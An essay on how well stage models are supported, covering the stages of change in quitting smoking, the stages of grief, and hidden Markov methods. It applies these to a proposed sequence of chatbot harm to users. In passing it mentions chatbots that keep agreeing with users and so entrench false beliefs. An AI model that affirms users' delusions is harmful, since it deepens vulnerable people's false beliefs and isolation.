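A group in the Netherlands tried to repair the definitions by basing the stages before quitting on intention alone. Preparation means planning to quit within a month, and contemplation means planning to quit within six months but not within one. Someone who has never tried to quit can now be in the preparation stage. But people with a set quit date still move from contemplation to preparation just because time passes, and the new definitions don't correct results based on the old ones.

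### Quitting on the spur of the moment

In 2005 Robert West, director of tobacco studies at University College London, called for researchers to abandon the model. He objected to its arbitrary boundaries and to its assumption that people typically make coherent and stable plans. *"Catastrophic" pathways to smoking cessation* (West and Sohal, 2006) reported evidence on that assumption from a household survey in England of 918 smokers who had tried to quit and 996 ex-smokers. Of the smokers, 48.6% said they had started their latest attempt as soon as they decided to quit.

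Unplanned attempts were also more likely to last. Among people whose latest attempt had begun between six months and five years earlier, 183 of 280 unplanned attempts (65%) lasted at least six months, compared with 140 of 331 planned ones (42%). West and Sohal report that the odds of lasting that long were 2.6 times higher for unplanned attempts (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.6). The success rate was about 1.5 times as high.

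West explained the pattern with catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics that describes how gradual pressure can produce sudden change. In Cancer Research UK's *Stopping smoking suddenly can be key to success* (2006), he says that dissatisfaction with smoking builds up "a kind of tension" until a small trigger is enough to make someone quit. A smoker who decides to quit later may already be less committed. On this explanation, planning itself does no harm, and West said the results did not mean everyone should stop without planning.

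Prochaska answered in the BMJ's online responses to the paper. He argued that the survey, taken at face value, would count against almost every proven treatment for smoking, because most of them help people set a quit date. He put more trust in the hundreds of randomised trials that, in his view, show that planning helps. He also thought it made no sense to include ex-smokers, since their attempts had succeeded by definition.

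West replied that the paper had never called planning a bad idea, and that a success rate has to include the people who succeeded, in this case the ex-smokers. He was right about the second point, but the gap between unplanned and planned attempts remains even without the ex-smokers. Salaheddin Mahmud of the University of Manitoba, who sided with Prochaska, set out the counts for people who were smoking again by the time of the survey. Of their unplanned attempts, 59 of 155 (38%) had lasted six months, compared with 49 of 236 planned ones (21%).

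Forgetting is a more serious problem. Another respondent pointed out that someone who throws away a packet on impulse and lights up again the next day may not remember it as a serious attempt, whereas weeks of planning are hard to forget. If smokers forget failed unplanned attempts, unplanned quitting will look more successful than it is. For planned and unplanned attempts to have equal success rates, smokers would need to have forgotten roughly 153 of 250 failed unplanned attempts (61%) while remembering every failed planned one.

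That much forgetting is possible. *Estimated Failure to Report Unsuccessful Quit Attempts by Type of Cessation Aid* (Perski, West and Brown, 2022) used a survey of 5,892 smokers in England to estimate how many failed attempts go unreported. After three months, the figure was as high as 97% for some unaided attempts. West had defended the original result by showing that it also held for attempts made six to 12 months earlier, but if smokers forget this quickly, they would already have forgotten many failures by then. The finding that unplanned attempts succeed more often is therefore uncertain.

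The same forgetting strengthens West's other finding. If smokers forget unplanned attempts more readily than planned ones, the true share of unplanned attempts is higher than the survey suggests. West told Prochaska that the real challenge to the stages was how common sudden quitting is and how often it works. Unplanned attempts were also common in other surveys, though the figures vary. In *To what extent do smokers plan quit attempts*, 51.6% of people described their latest attempt as unplanned (67.1% of ex-smokers and 36.7% of smokers). *Indexing Quit-Smoking Interest among Norwegian Smokers 2019-2021* gives 30.6% for daily smokers and 50.9% for occasional ones. It also cites research in which spontaneous attempts were about as successful as planned ones, which would be enough to support West's argument.

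West and Sohal's finding doesn't by itself refute the order of the stages, because they asked whether people had planned their attempt, not which stage they had been in the week before. A smoker could have thought seriously about quitting for a month and then stopped on impulse after a bad cough. She would have gone through contemplation, and perhaps preparation, without setting a date.

Studies that recorded the stage beforehand are more relevant. According to the Norwegian paper, recent research finds that smokers attempt to quit from every stage, and that the present stage predicts the next one only to a limited extent. By contrast, Martin, Velicer and Fava's latent transition analysis of smokers found forward moves more likely than backward ones. That supports a general direction of movement, which would also appear if people tended to rise along a single scale of readiness.

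Some defenders of the model claimed more than the data support. Peter O'Loughlin, an addictions counsellor, wrote in the BMJ responses that years of anti-smoking advertising must already have taken sudden quitters through the stages, and that it didn't matter whether they were conscious of it. If a stage can pass without the person knowing and without leaving any other sign, no survey could find someone who skipped it, even though advertising may well have influenced people who never noticed it.

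Smokers may also quit in more than one way. Smith, Carter and colleagues (2017), in *Measured, opportunistic, unexpected and naïve quitting*, interviewed 37 Australians who had stopped smoking in the previous six to 24 months and sorted their experiences into the four types in the title. If those types are sound, the stages might describe some quitters quite well and others hardly at all. But all 37 had succeeded, so the interviews can't show how often each kind of attempt fails.

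### What the defenders can point to

DiClemente replied to West's 2005 call the same year, describing the obituary as premature in the reply's title. Prochaska's *Moving beyond the transtheoretical model* (2006) followed in the journal Addiction. The case for the model also rests on results beyond smoking surveys.

One of these is that a patient's stage predicts how well they do in treatment. *Stages of change* (2011) combined 39 studies covering 8,238 psychotherapy patients and found that those who began at a more advanced stage generally made more progress. The effect size was 0.46, nearly half a standard deviation, which is large enough to matter to a therapist. But the analysis also included related measures of readiness, and a continuous scale of readiness would predict progress too. Patients who badly want to change will probably do better than those who came because someone else wanted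 them to, whether or not wanting to change comes in stages.

Prochaska and Velicer also report consistent patterns across 12 health behaviours in how people weigh the pros and cons of changing. People who are not considering change see mostly disadvantages, and those further along see more advantages. This fits the model, but it would also appear if people gradually became keener to change and researchers then divided them into five groups.

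Much of the supportive evidence has this weakness because it comes from surveys that compare people in different stages at one point in time. Sutton, like Weinstein and colleagues, wants experiments that give people help matched or mismatched to their stage, and studies that follow people from stage to stage.

### Trials with the stages taken out

If smokers at different stages need different help, programmes that match help to stage should do better than programmes that don't. Trials testing this began to accumulate in the 1990s, and the first large reviews were unfavourable. Riemsma, Pattenden and colleagues (2002) looked at several kinds of behaviour in *A systematic review of the effectiveness of interventions* and concluded that the approach was more highly regarded than the evidence warranted. For the smoking part of that work, *Systematic review of the effectiveness of stage based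 interventions* (Riemsma, Pattenden and Bridle, 2003) covered 23 randomised trials, eight of which reported effects in favour of stage-based programmes. They concluded that, overall, such programmes were no more effective at changing smoking than other programmes or no programme.

A count of favourable trials is hard to interpret, though, because some trials compared a stage-based programme with nothing and others compared it with another programme. *Stage-based interventions for smoking cessation* (Cahill, Lancaster and Green, 2010) separated these comparisons. It reviewed 41 trials with more than 33,000 participants for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. The risk ratio in the table is the share of people in the stage-based group who stayed off cigarettes for at least six months, divided by the same share in the comparison group. A value of 1 means no difference.

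| Stage-based programme | Comparison | Trials | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-help materials | The same kind of materials without stages | 2 | 0.93 (0.62 to 1.39) |
| Counselling | The same kind of counselling without stages | 2 | 1.00 (0.82 to 1.22) |
| Self-help systems | Any standard self-help support | 6 | 1.27 (1.01 to 1.59) |
| Self-help | Usual care, or assessment only | 12 | 1.32 (1.17 to 1.48) |
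| Individual counselling | Any control condition | 13 | 1.24 (1.08 to 1.42) |

The last two rows are encouraging for smokers, but they don't show that the model is right, because a programme can beat usual care even if its stages aren't real. Suppose 5% of smokers quit without help and a decent booklet raises this to 6.5%. If someone printed 12 versions of the booklet, one for each star sign, with the same sound advice in each, the astrological edition would have a risk ratio of 1.3 compared with no booklet and 1.0 compared with the plain booklet. Only the second comparison would show that the star signs add nothing to the advice.

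The first two rows report that second comparison and show no clear advantage for the stages. The third row is harder to interpret because stage-based systems beat standard self-help but weren't compared with an unstaged version of the same programme. Computer-written advice that responds to a person's answers may help because it feels personal or arrives more often. Similarly, stage-matched programmes for pregnant smokers worked better but were also more intensive, so the stages may not explain the benefit.

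This evidence comes from only four trials. The interval for self-help materials runs from 0.62 to 1.39, so the data are compatible with adapting the materials to stage cutting success by more than a third or raising it by almost two fifths. The interval for counselling is narrower but still includes a gain of 22%. Cahill and colleagues therefore call the added value of adapting help to stage "uncertain".

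Defenders can also blame the way researchers ran the trials. Riemsma and colleagues found it unclear in a number of trials whether the programme was properly stage-based. A stage-matched programme can also only work if the sorting rules put people in the right stage, and they may not. Sutton makes the general point that when a prediction fails, the fault could lie with the theory or with the measure of stage. The trials are therefore better evidence about the stages as researchers measured them than about whether some better set of stages exists. But if the rules sort people too badly for the trials to count against the model, the studies that used the same rules are also weak evidence for it.

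### Where the dispute stands

The Cochrane review remains the main evidence on smoking. Cochrane's page now dates it 2022, but it has the same identifier as the 2010 version, whose last search for trials was in August 2010. A 2014 Cochrane review of weight-loss programmes based on the model reached no firm conclusions because the studies were imprecise and at risk of bias. Nobody has produced the large, direct comparisons that might resolve the question.

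Practitioners still use the model. *Breaking the habit*, a review of the costs and results of smoking programmes in Europe, uses its stages to help classify them. *Preoperative Smoking Cessation in Chronic Respiratory Disease* bases a community programme on the model, while conceding that there is little evidence for continuing to use it. Perhaps practitioners keep it because the stages give nurses sensible questions to ask. Remembering that some patients aren't ready to quit may also make nurses more understanding.

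Using the model as a reason to withhold help can do harm. A Dutch respondent to West and Sohal wrote that a doctor would talk about nicotine replacement with a patient in the first two stages, but would rather not prescribe it yet. Prochaska and Velicer's rule of thumb puts 80% of the people at risk in those stages. If many smokers quit on impulse, some of these patients will be ready to quit that day but will leave without a prescription. Cahill and colleagues found no support for limiting advice and encouragement to smokers who seem to be in preparation or action. A chatbot company that warned only users in a supposed late stage would take the same kind of risk on weaker evidence.

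### A definition for one AI stage

These problems could recur in Au Yeung and colleagues' third phase. Like the preparation stage, it groups several things under one label: firmer beliefs, withdrawal from other people and reliance on the chatbot as sole confidant. These need not occur together.

A man might be certain that he has made a great mathematical discovery but still eat with his family every evening and call professors about his discovery. He would be in the third phase or later judged by his beliefs, but in the first judged by his social life. If a researcher requires all the signs of a phase, the man is in none. If any one sign is enough, he is in the same phase as a lonely woman who talks only to her chatbot and has no false beliefs.

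Sutton recommends defining stages by events, such as making a decision, rather than by arbitrary periods of time. For a fixed belief, the event could be the first time a user meets a specific contradiction and restates the belief unchanged. The contradiction might be a failed calculation or a doubtful reply from one of the professors. Some users will never meet a contradiction, particularly if the chatbot keeps agreeing with them, so this definition can't show whether their belief is fixed. The researcher should record their state as unknown.

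The researcher would then need to define and date withdrawal and attachment separately. Withdrawal might turn out to come before the fixed belief in some users, after it in others, and not at all in the man with the professors. A definition that required a fixed belief "in a user who has become attached to the chatbot" would rule out such exceptions in advance by putting attachment first in every case, much as the definition of preparation includes only smokers who have already tried to quit.

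## What tests of the stages of grief found

Most people know the stages of grief as denial, anger, bargaining, depression and acceptance. The best-known test of the stages found roughly the predicted order in averages across many people. Such averages are also the kind of result a chatbot company could most easily produce from its own data.

### From dying patients to widows

In the autumn of 1965, four theology students in Chicago asked Elisabeth Kübler-Ross to help them study dying, and she proposed asking dying people themselves, according to the EKR Foundation's page on her book *On Death and Dying*. A seriously ill patient talked with her week after week. Time's *Dying* reported that the interviews grew into a hospital seminar in which terminal patients taught medical and theology students, nurses and social workers. In her 1969 book, Kübler-Ross concluded that patients typically struggled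 through the five stages.

*Stages of Grief Portrayed on the Internet* (Avis, Stroebe and Schut, 2021) traces how the stages, first used to describe dying people, came to be applied to the bereaved. Kübler-Ross's 1969 book already had a chapter on patients' families. In 2005 she and David Kessler published a book about the stages in bereavement, and a third book, published after her death, added meaning as a sixth stage. But dying patients and bereaved people face different losses, so interviews with one group are weak evidence about the other.

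By 2005 Kübler-Ross and Kessler were writing that the stages "are not stops on some linear timeline in grief", and that some people skip stages or go through them in a different order. This account is more believable than a fixed sequence, but it lacks most of what makes a stage model testable, because it lists five common responses without predicting their order.

### The Yale study

The main test is *An empirical examination of the stage theory of grief* (Maciejewski, Zhang and colleagues, 2007), which followed 233 bereaved people in Connecticut for up to 24 months after a death. The researchers looked for disbelief, yearning, anger, depression and acceptance, in that order. This sequence draws on the work of the psychiatrists John Bowlby and Colin Murray Parkes. It differs from Kübler-Ross's own list, which includes bargaining.

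The researchers contacted 575 people, and 317 responded. NEJM Clinician reports that the researchers excluded 26% of the respondents because of a traumatic death, missing data or complicated grief, which is unusually severe and lasting. The exclusions left mostly older widows and removed some of the people most likely to depart from a normal sequence.

Interviewers asked one question about each response, in three periods after the death. Psychiatric News gives the average scores, on a scale from 1 (less than once a month) to 5 (several times a day). The last column shows when each average curve peaked after the researchers rescaled it.

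| Response | Average score, months 1–6 | Average score, months 12–24 | Peak after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disbelief | 2.27 | 1.61 | Month 1 |
| Yearning | 3.77 | 2.64 | Month 4 |
| Anger | 1.87 | 1.55 | Month 5 |
| Depression | 2.29 | 1.80 | Month 6 |
| Acceptance | 4.11 | 4.70 | Still rising at the end |

Acceptance was the most common response throughout, although under the stage theory it should arrive last. Yearning was much more common than disbelief, which should dominate at first. The predicted order appeared only when the researchers rescaled each curve to run from 0 to 1, which removes differences in how common the responses are and leaves their timing.

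Holly Prigerson, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that the results "both confirm and disconfirm" the stage theory, and that the five responses were extremely unlikely to peak in this order by chance. Five responses can peak in 120 orders, so the chance would be 1 in 120 if every order were equally likely. But acceptance will come last in any group that gradually recovers. That leaves 24 orders for the other four, which raises the chance to 1 in 24.

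The timing of the interviews is a bigger problem. Pallimed's *Good Grief* (2007), a commentary by palliative-care clinicians who admired the study, notes that the first interview came an average of 6.3 months after the death. By then all four painful responses had peaked. The early part of each curve, where the order appears, therefore depends on the participants the researchers happened to interview early.

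### The criticisms and the reply

In letters to the journal, George Bonanno and Kathrin Boerner pointed out that acceptance was the most frequent response even in the earliest months, and others doubted that a single question could measure a response properly. The study's researchers replied that their questions were among the most informative for assessing prolonged grief disorder. But they had excluded people with this disorder, so the reply is weak evidence of how well the questions work for the people they included.

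Prigerson attributed the high acceptance to most participants being older widows who had had time to prepare. People who had known for at least six months that the illness was terminal did report more acceptance. These widows may have gone through disbelief before the death, as a defender of the stages could argue, but the study can't show this because its interviews began afterward. Chat logs will likewise miss any earlier stages if a user was already attached to one chatbot before opening an account with another.

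In a later commentary, the researchers suggested that "states" of grief may be a more accurate term than stages. The four painful responses were highly correlated, and after about four months they declined together while acceptance rose, so they might all be aspects of one thing. An article from McGill University's science-communication office says the researchers undermined their own conclusions by suggesting this. Their suggestion is at least a large step towards the single-scale account.

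### Ordered averages without ordered lives

Even if the averages peaked in perfect order, that would not show that anyone went through the stages in that order. Suppose researchers follow 300 bereaved people for three months. One hundred feel disbelief only in month 1, another hundred feel anger only in month 2, and the last hundred feel sadness only in month 3. The averages peak in order, although nobody has had more than one of the three responses.

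Now suppose instead that 100 people go through disbelief, anger and sadness in turn, and the other 200 feel none of them.

| | Disbelief, month 1 | Anger, month 2 | Sadness, month 3 | People who went through all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate groups | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0 of 300 |
| One group with three stages | 33% | 33% | 33% | 100 of 300 |

The monthly averages are the same in both cases, and would be even with 300,000 people. Researchers can tell the two cases apart only by linking each person's answers across the months. A platform-wide rise in affectionate messages, followed by a rise in delusional ones, would be just as ambiguous.

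The Yale researchers interviewed the same people three times, which is too few to observe five successive peaks in one person. They therefore could not have seen the whole sequence even if every participant had gone through it.

The average acceptance score in the first six months was 4.11, so at least 70% of people must have scored 3 or more, long before the stage theory predicts acceptance. Some of them may have meant only that they knew the death had happened, whereas Kübler-Ross meant something more like peace. Unless that explains most of the answers, the finding is much stronger evidence against acceptance as a final stage than the order of the peaks is for the sequence.

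### A second test in younger people

In *An examination of stage theory of grief*, Holland and Neimeyer (2010) studied the same five responses in an ethnically diverse sample of young adults, of whom 441 had lost someone to natural causes and 173 to violence. They found limited support for the stages. People approaching the second anniversary of the death showed more distress and less acceptance, which is hard to reconcile with steady progress towards acceptance.

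How much sense people had made of the death predicted their responses much better than how long ago it happened. This is compatible with a stage theory, because stages need not happen on a fixed schedule, but it makes it harder to justify inferring a person's stage from the time since the death. FORRT's *An Empirical Examination of the Stage Theory of Grief*, an entry in a database of replications, lists this study as the only replication of the Yale study and records the outcome as mixed.

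### Several courses after the same kind of loss

*Resilience to Loss and Chronic Grief* (Bonanno, Wortman and colleagues, 2002) is the most useful study for chatbot research, although it did not set out to test the five stages. It used data from a survey of 1,532 married people in the Detroit area, in which interviewers measured depression before any of them lost a spouse. The analysis covered the 205 people who were later widowed and were interviewed both six and 18 months after the death.

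The researchers sorted people by how their depression scores changed. In the table, 0 is the average for the whole survey, and higher scores mean more depression.

| Course | Before the death | 6 months after | 18 months after | Share of the 205 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resilient | −0.34 | −0.44 | −0.54 | 45.9% |
| Chronic grief | −0.53 | 1.30 | 1.38 | 15.6% |
| Common grief | −0.45 | 0.76 | −0.41 | 10.7% |
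| Depressed, then improved | 2.02 | −0.07 | −0.17 | 10.2% |
| Chronic depression | 1.16 | 1.77 | 1.65 | 7.8% |
| Other courses | | | | 9.8% |

The average score of the five named groups, weighted by size, is about 0 before the death, about 0.2 at six months and about 0 again at 18 months. This average resembles a mild version of common grief, in which people become depressed and then recover, but only 22 of the 205 people followed that course.

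People with chronic grief and people with chronic depression had similar scores at 18 months, but the interviews before the death showed that those with chronic grief had not been depressed while their spouse was alive. Of the people with chronic grief, 44% had lost a healthy spouse, compared with none of those whose depression lifted. The separate-routes account predicts differences like these.

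Believers in stages can explain the resilient group by saying that these people were in denial. Bonanno and colleagues cite a survey in which 65% of bereavement researchers and clinicians thought that an absence of grief usually came from denial or inhibition. Others suspected that such people had been cold or unhappily married. Bonanno's team checked those suspicions against the earlier interviews and found no significant difference between the resilient group and the people who grieved in warmth, avoidance of closeness or marriage quality. This doesn't rule out denial, but it removes some of the reasons for assuming it.

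The study has limits as a test of stages. It sorted people by depression, not by disbelief or anger, and a person could have been in despair for two months and recovered before the first interview. Even the resilient group reported some yearning and other symptoms of grief. The share of people in each group also depends on the method. *Beyond normality in the study of bereavement* later reanalyzed the same data using a statistical model instead of fixed cut-offs. It found four courses similar in shape to those in the original study, but put resilience at 66.3%. There is therefore better evidence that several courses exist than for how common each one is.

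Studies with more frequent measurements could show what happens between interviews. Avis and colleagues cite one in which emotional wellbeing swung back and forth after a loss rather than moving through stages. Nobody seems to have measured all five responses often enough, in enough people, to count how many go through them in order. *Grief and grief support needs in Canada* calls stage models "thoroughly debunked", which is fair if the models claim that everyone must follow the sequence, but it is less clear that no mourner ever does.

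### Teaching people to expect stages

Stage models can affect the people they describe. Stroebe, Schut and Boerner (2017) argue in *Cautioning Health-Care Professionals* that professionals often treat the stages as a course that bereaved people must follow to adapt, and that everyone, including the bereaved, should discard the theory.

Avis and colleagues explain how the harm could arise. A widow who never feels angry may conclude that she is grieving wrongly, and may look for therapy she doesn't need. Her relatives may think she didn't love her husband, or lose patience when she fails to move on, just when she needs their support. In a survey they cite, 30% of the public thought it was definitely true that grief moves through predictable stages from denial to acceptance, and another 38% thought it was probably true. The figures were 8% and 38% among mental health professionals.

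Warning readers that the stages of grief may come in any order still implies that they should expect the stages. Avis and colleagues examined 44 websites that described the five stages. Twenty-six cautioned that the stages are not linear, but 22 presented the stages' existence as fact, and only four mentioned the lack of research.

The evidence that the stages cause harm is fairly thin. It consists largely of reports from clinicians and counsellors, along with research on how people treat those who break social norms. *Recovering the body in grief* notes that some bereaved people find the stages helpful. A cheap trial could compare people who were taught the stages with people who were told that grief varies.

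People could make similar mistakes with chatbots. Parents who have read that attachment comes first might panic about a daughter who enjoys talking to a companion app, and overlook a son who has no affection for ChatGPT but believes it has revealed a conspiracy to him. Richard Schulz, an early critic of Kübler-Ross's work, said in The Christian Century that the five stages persist partly because "it's easy to come up with examples that fit the theory". It will be just as easy to come up with examples that fit any plausible sequence of chatbot harm.

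### What to count in each user

An analysis of chatbot harm therefore has to report what happened to individual users before it reports any averages. For attachment and fixed false belief, every user in the study belongs in one of six groups:

| Group | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Attachment, then belief | Fits the proposed order |
| Belief, then attachment | Contradicts it |
| Belief without attachment | Contradicts the claim that attachment must come first |
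| Attachment without belief | Shows how often the supposed first step leads no further during the study |
| Neither | Completes the total, so that researchers can calculate risks |
| Order unknown | Shows how much the records leave open |

The last group should include users who already had both states when the records began and users in whom both appeared between the same two observations. If this group is large, researchers can't treat the remaining users as typical. For a longer sequence, researchers need the same counts for each pair of states, plus the number of users who went through the whole sequence, because steps seen in different users can be combined into a path that no single user followed.

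Researchers should also publish how often they observed each user and the user's condition before heavy chatbot use began. Bonanno and colleagues tried several cut-offs for depression and found that the share of people following each course changed slightly, but the links between each course and its predictors held. A chatbot study should likewise try several definitions of attachment, since a looser one will move some users from "belief without attachment" into the group that fits the theory.

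## Statistical models that detect ordered hidden states

To count the users who became attached before they formed a false belief, researchers need a date for each change, which they rarely have. Usually a human or software coder reads a week of someone's messages and gives the week a label such as "attached", and some of the labels will be wrong. A hidden Markov model allows for such errors. It assumes that a person moves between hidden states and that each state has its own probability of producing each label, so researchers can infer the states from the labels.

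The usual Markov assumption is that a person's next state depends only on their present state, not on how they got there. *Dynamic Latent Class Structural Equation Modeling* (2025), a tutorial, describes a looser version in which the next state can depend on several earlier states. This version might suit chatbot users better, because someone who has just given up a delusion may be more likely to take it up again than someone who never had one, even though both are now in the same state of ordinary use.

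### Three sets of probabilities

Bartolucci, Farcomeni and Pennoni (2010), in *An overview of latent Markov models for longitudinal categorical data*, build the model from three ingredients:

1. starting probabilities, the share of people in each state at the first observation;
2. transition probabilities, the chance of each state next week given the state this week;
3. marker probabilities, the chance of each marker in each state.

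The third set might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Hidden state | Declares love for the chatbot in a given week | Calls the chatbot sentient in a given week |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 1% | 2% |
| Attachment | 40% | 15% |
| Fixed false belief | 20% | 50% |

Neither marker is enough on its own to tell which state a user is in. A user who calls the chatbot sentient is probably not in the ordinary-use state, but could be in either of the other two.

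Since nobody knows which path a user took through the states, the calculation adds up all the paths that could have produced the record:

likelihood = sum over all paths of [ start(s₁) × marker(y₁ | s₁) × move(s₁ → s₂) × marker(y₂ | s₂) × … ]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the hidden states in weeks 1 and 2, and y₁ and y₂ are the markers that the coder recorded. Software then searches for the probabilities that make everyone's combined records as likely as possible. With three states and a year of weekly records, there are about 6 × 10²⁴ possible paths per person, but the forward recursion avoids listing them by keeping one running total per state. The search can stop before it finds the best probabilities, so Bartolucci and colleagues recommend repeating it from several random starting points.

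The formula assumes that markers from different weeks are independent once the state is known. Chat logs will not fit this assumption well. For example, a user who calls the chatbot "my love" as a running joke will do it every week, and the model will count each use as separate evidence of attachment.

### Where the zeros go

In the model, a claim about the order of states is a claim about which transition probabilities are zero. In the next three tables, the row is the state this week, the column is the state next week, and the numbers are again invented.

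With free movement, every transition is possible:

| | Ordinary use | Attachment | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary use** | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| **Attachment** | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| **False belief** | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 |

A forward-only model has zeros below the diagonal, but people can still skip a state:

| | Ordinary use | Attachment | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary use** | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
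| **Attachment** | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| **False belief** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Strict one-step order also rules out the skip:

| | Ordinary use | Attachment | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary use** | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0 |
| **Attachment** | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| **False belief** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Forward-only movement suits some theories of child development, in which children never return to an earlier stage. A stage theory of chatbot harm doesn't require it, since Weinstein and colleagues allow people to return to earlier stages. Evidence that users recover would therefore refute the last two tables without refuting the stages. The most important cell is at the top right, and it must be zero if the strong claim is true.

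That zero applies only to a specific time interval. Suppose the strict table is right from week to week, but researchers survey users only twice, 26 weeks apart. At the second survey, about 49% of those who started in ordinary use would have a false belief. They would all have passed through attachment between the surveys, but they would appear to have skipped it.

Definitions can also put zeros in the transition table before anyone collects data. For example, nobody who has smoked can go back to never having smoked. Similarly, if a researcher defines a state as "has ever called the chatbot sentient", users can enter it but never leave, so a forward-only model will fit perfectly regardless of users' psychology.

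### Three weeks of labels

A small example shows how much evidence one apparent reversal provides. Suppose there are two states, everyone begins in state 1, and each week a person in state 1 has a 10% chance of moving to state 2. The weekly labels are correct 80% of the time, and one user's labels are 1, 2, 1.

In the forward-only model, nobody leaves state 2. In the rival model, a person in state 2 has a 0.3 chance of returning to state 1 each week. Four paths matter:

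| True path | Chance of labels 1, 2, 1 on this path | Chance of path, forward-only | Chance of path, with returns | Product, forward-only | Product, with returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.128 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.1037 | 0.1037 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 0.032 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.0029 | 0.0029 |
| 1, 2, 2 | 0.128 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.0128 | 0.0090 |
| 1, 2, 1 | 0.512 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.0154 |
| **Total** | | 1 | 1 | **0.119** | **0.131** |

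The labels are only 1.1 times as likely under the model that allows returns as under the one that doesn't, even though they appear to show a user moving forward and coming back. The first row shows that the most likely explanation under both models is that the user never left state 1 and the coder mislabeled the middle week. Even in the model that allows returns, this explanation has a probability of 79%, compared with 12% for a real return.

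Adding people strengthens the evidence slowly. If returns happen at this rate and researchers know all the other probabilities, they would need roughly 1,800 people with three weekly labels each for the evidence to favour returns by an expected 20 to 1. They would need more people if they had to estimate the other probabilities from the same data. If the labels were always right, one person with the labels 1, 2, 1 would refute the forward-only model.

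Longer records are a better investment. Take one user with four weeks labelled 1, then four labelled 2, then four labelled 1. Those twelve labels are about 10.6 times as likely with returns as without, because the forward-only model now has to put at least four labels down to error. (This assumes that coders' mistakes are independent. A coder who misreads the same role play four weeks running has really made one mistake.)

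The example also shows how a forward-only model can appear to fit data that should count against it. If the software estimates label accuracy, it can treat each reversal as a coding error and report a lower accuracy. Researchers can guard against this by checking a sample of the labels by hand. If a forward-only model fits only when the labels are 65% accurate, a hand check that finds 90% accuracy is evidence against the model.

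After the model is fitted, treating each user's most likely state as their true state can bias later estimates and make their confidence intervals unreliable. *Treatment Effect Modification by Latent Classes* (Lan, Kallus and Chou, 2026) tested this in a simulation with three hidden states, in which a treatment had effects of −1, 0 and 1. When 80% of the assignments were correct, the estimated effect in the third state shrank from 1 to about 0.7, because some of the people assigned to that state belonged to another. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only about 32% of the time, averaged over the states. A method that used each person's probabilities of being in each state produced intervals that contained the true effect as often as they should. The simulation used a sample of 50,000 people, so collecting more data doesn't solve the problem.

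### The smoking study and its successors

Most psychological studies collect a few rounds of questionnaires rather than weekly logs, and latent transition analysis is the version of the model for such data. It sorts people into hidden groups by their answers in each round and estimates the chance of moving from each group to every other group by the next round. *Piecewise modeling for longitudinal psychological research*, a tutorial, notes that the method does not directly model continuous change. The method describes moves between groups once a researcher has decided to look for groups.

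Graham, Collins and colleagues developed the method with stages in mind. *Modeling Transitions in Latent Stage-Sequential Processes* presents it as a way to test stage models and uses it to compare two accounts of how young adolescents start using drugs and alcohol.

The best-known application to the stages of change is by Martin, Velicer and Fava (1996), in *Latent Transition Analysis to the Stages of Change for Smoking Cessation*. They assessed 545 smokers and former smokers five times over two years and compared three models:

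| Model | One stage forward | One stage back | Two stages forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| II | Allowed | Allowed | Not allowed |
| III | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Model III fitted best. Forward moves were more likely than backward ones, and moves to a neighbouring stage were more likely than jumps of two stages.

The strictly ordered model was therefore not the best of the three, at least at six-month intervals. Some people who seemed to jump two stages may have passed through the middle stage between assessments. The study compared only fairly orderly models. Even Model III ruled out falling back two stages at once, so the study doesn't show how any of the three would compare with a model that allowed free movement between stages. The participants had volunteered in response to recruitment, so probably more of them than usual were ready to move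 forward.

Martin and colleagues list three findings as consistent with the stages of change, including that movement "is not always linear". This is fair, because the model allows for relapse. But if both orderly and disorderly movement count in favour of a theory, a table of transitions between stages is a weak test of it. Anyone planning a similar study of chatbot users should say in advance which cells of the table would have to be near zero if the theory is right.

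A larger study found less support for ordered stages. *Using latent class and latent transition analysis to examine the transtheoretical model* (2009) analyzed data on 4,125 adolescents in central England, both smokers and nonsmokers. It found reasonable support for the questions that sort people into stages, but "no evidence of sequential stage transition". This study may be the closer parallel to chatbot harm because it included the stages of taking up smoking.

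A marijuana study that Bartolucci and colleagues describe appears more favourable to ordered stages. It followed 237 people, aged 13 in 1976, through five annual surveys and found three hidden states, which were no tendency to use the drug, incidental use and a high tendency. A statistical test did not reject a model in which people moved only one state at a time, in either direction. This is weak evidence for order because the sample was small and only 1.5% of people began in the highest state. The model also defined the three states as levels of a single tendency, so the rival account, a single scale of severity, would predict the same one-step movement.

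Hidden states need not form a sequence. In another of the overview's examples, criminal records from England and Wales yielded five states, including "violent offenders" and "theft and fraud offenders". Those in the theft and fraud group had a high chance of moving directly to the non-offender group, but few people would consider theft a stage in becoming a non-offender.

A transition table for a whole sample averages over everyone in it, so it can also hide differences between people. Norman, Velicer and colleagues (1998), in *Dynamic typology clustering within the stages of change for smoking cessation*, grouped smokers by their sequence of stages over time and found four main types: stable, progressing, vacillating and regressing.

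Some people also have a characteristic way of answering questionnaires. An effusive person may score high on attachment in every round, and the standard analysis will then make attachment look like a very stable state. A newer version estimates a baseline for each person and measures changes from it. *Exploring the dynamics of fear of missing out in primary school students* compared the two versions on three rounds of data, and the version with personal baselines fitted clearly better. Chatbot users probably differ at least as much in how they write as people do in how they answer questionnaires.

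### Does one state raise the rate of the next?

Researchers can sometimes date events well enough to do without hidden states. A log may show the first day a user declared love for the chatbot and the first day he restated a false belief unchanged after a specific contradiction. Researchers can then use a multi-state hazard model to test whether the hazard of a false belief rises once a user becomes attached. The hazard is the rate at which false beliefs begin among people who don't yet have one.

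Suppose users who are not attached are observed for a total of 20,000 weeks, and four of them form a false belief. Attached users are observed for a total of 5,000 weeks, and six of them form one. The rates are 0.2 and 1.2 per 1,000 weeks, so the hazard ratio is 6.

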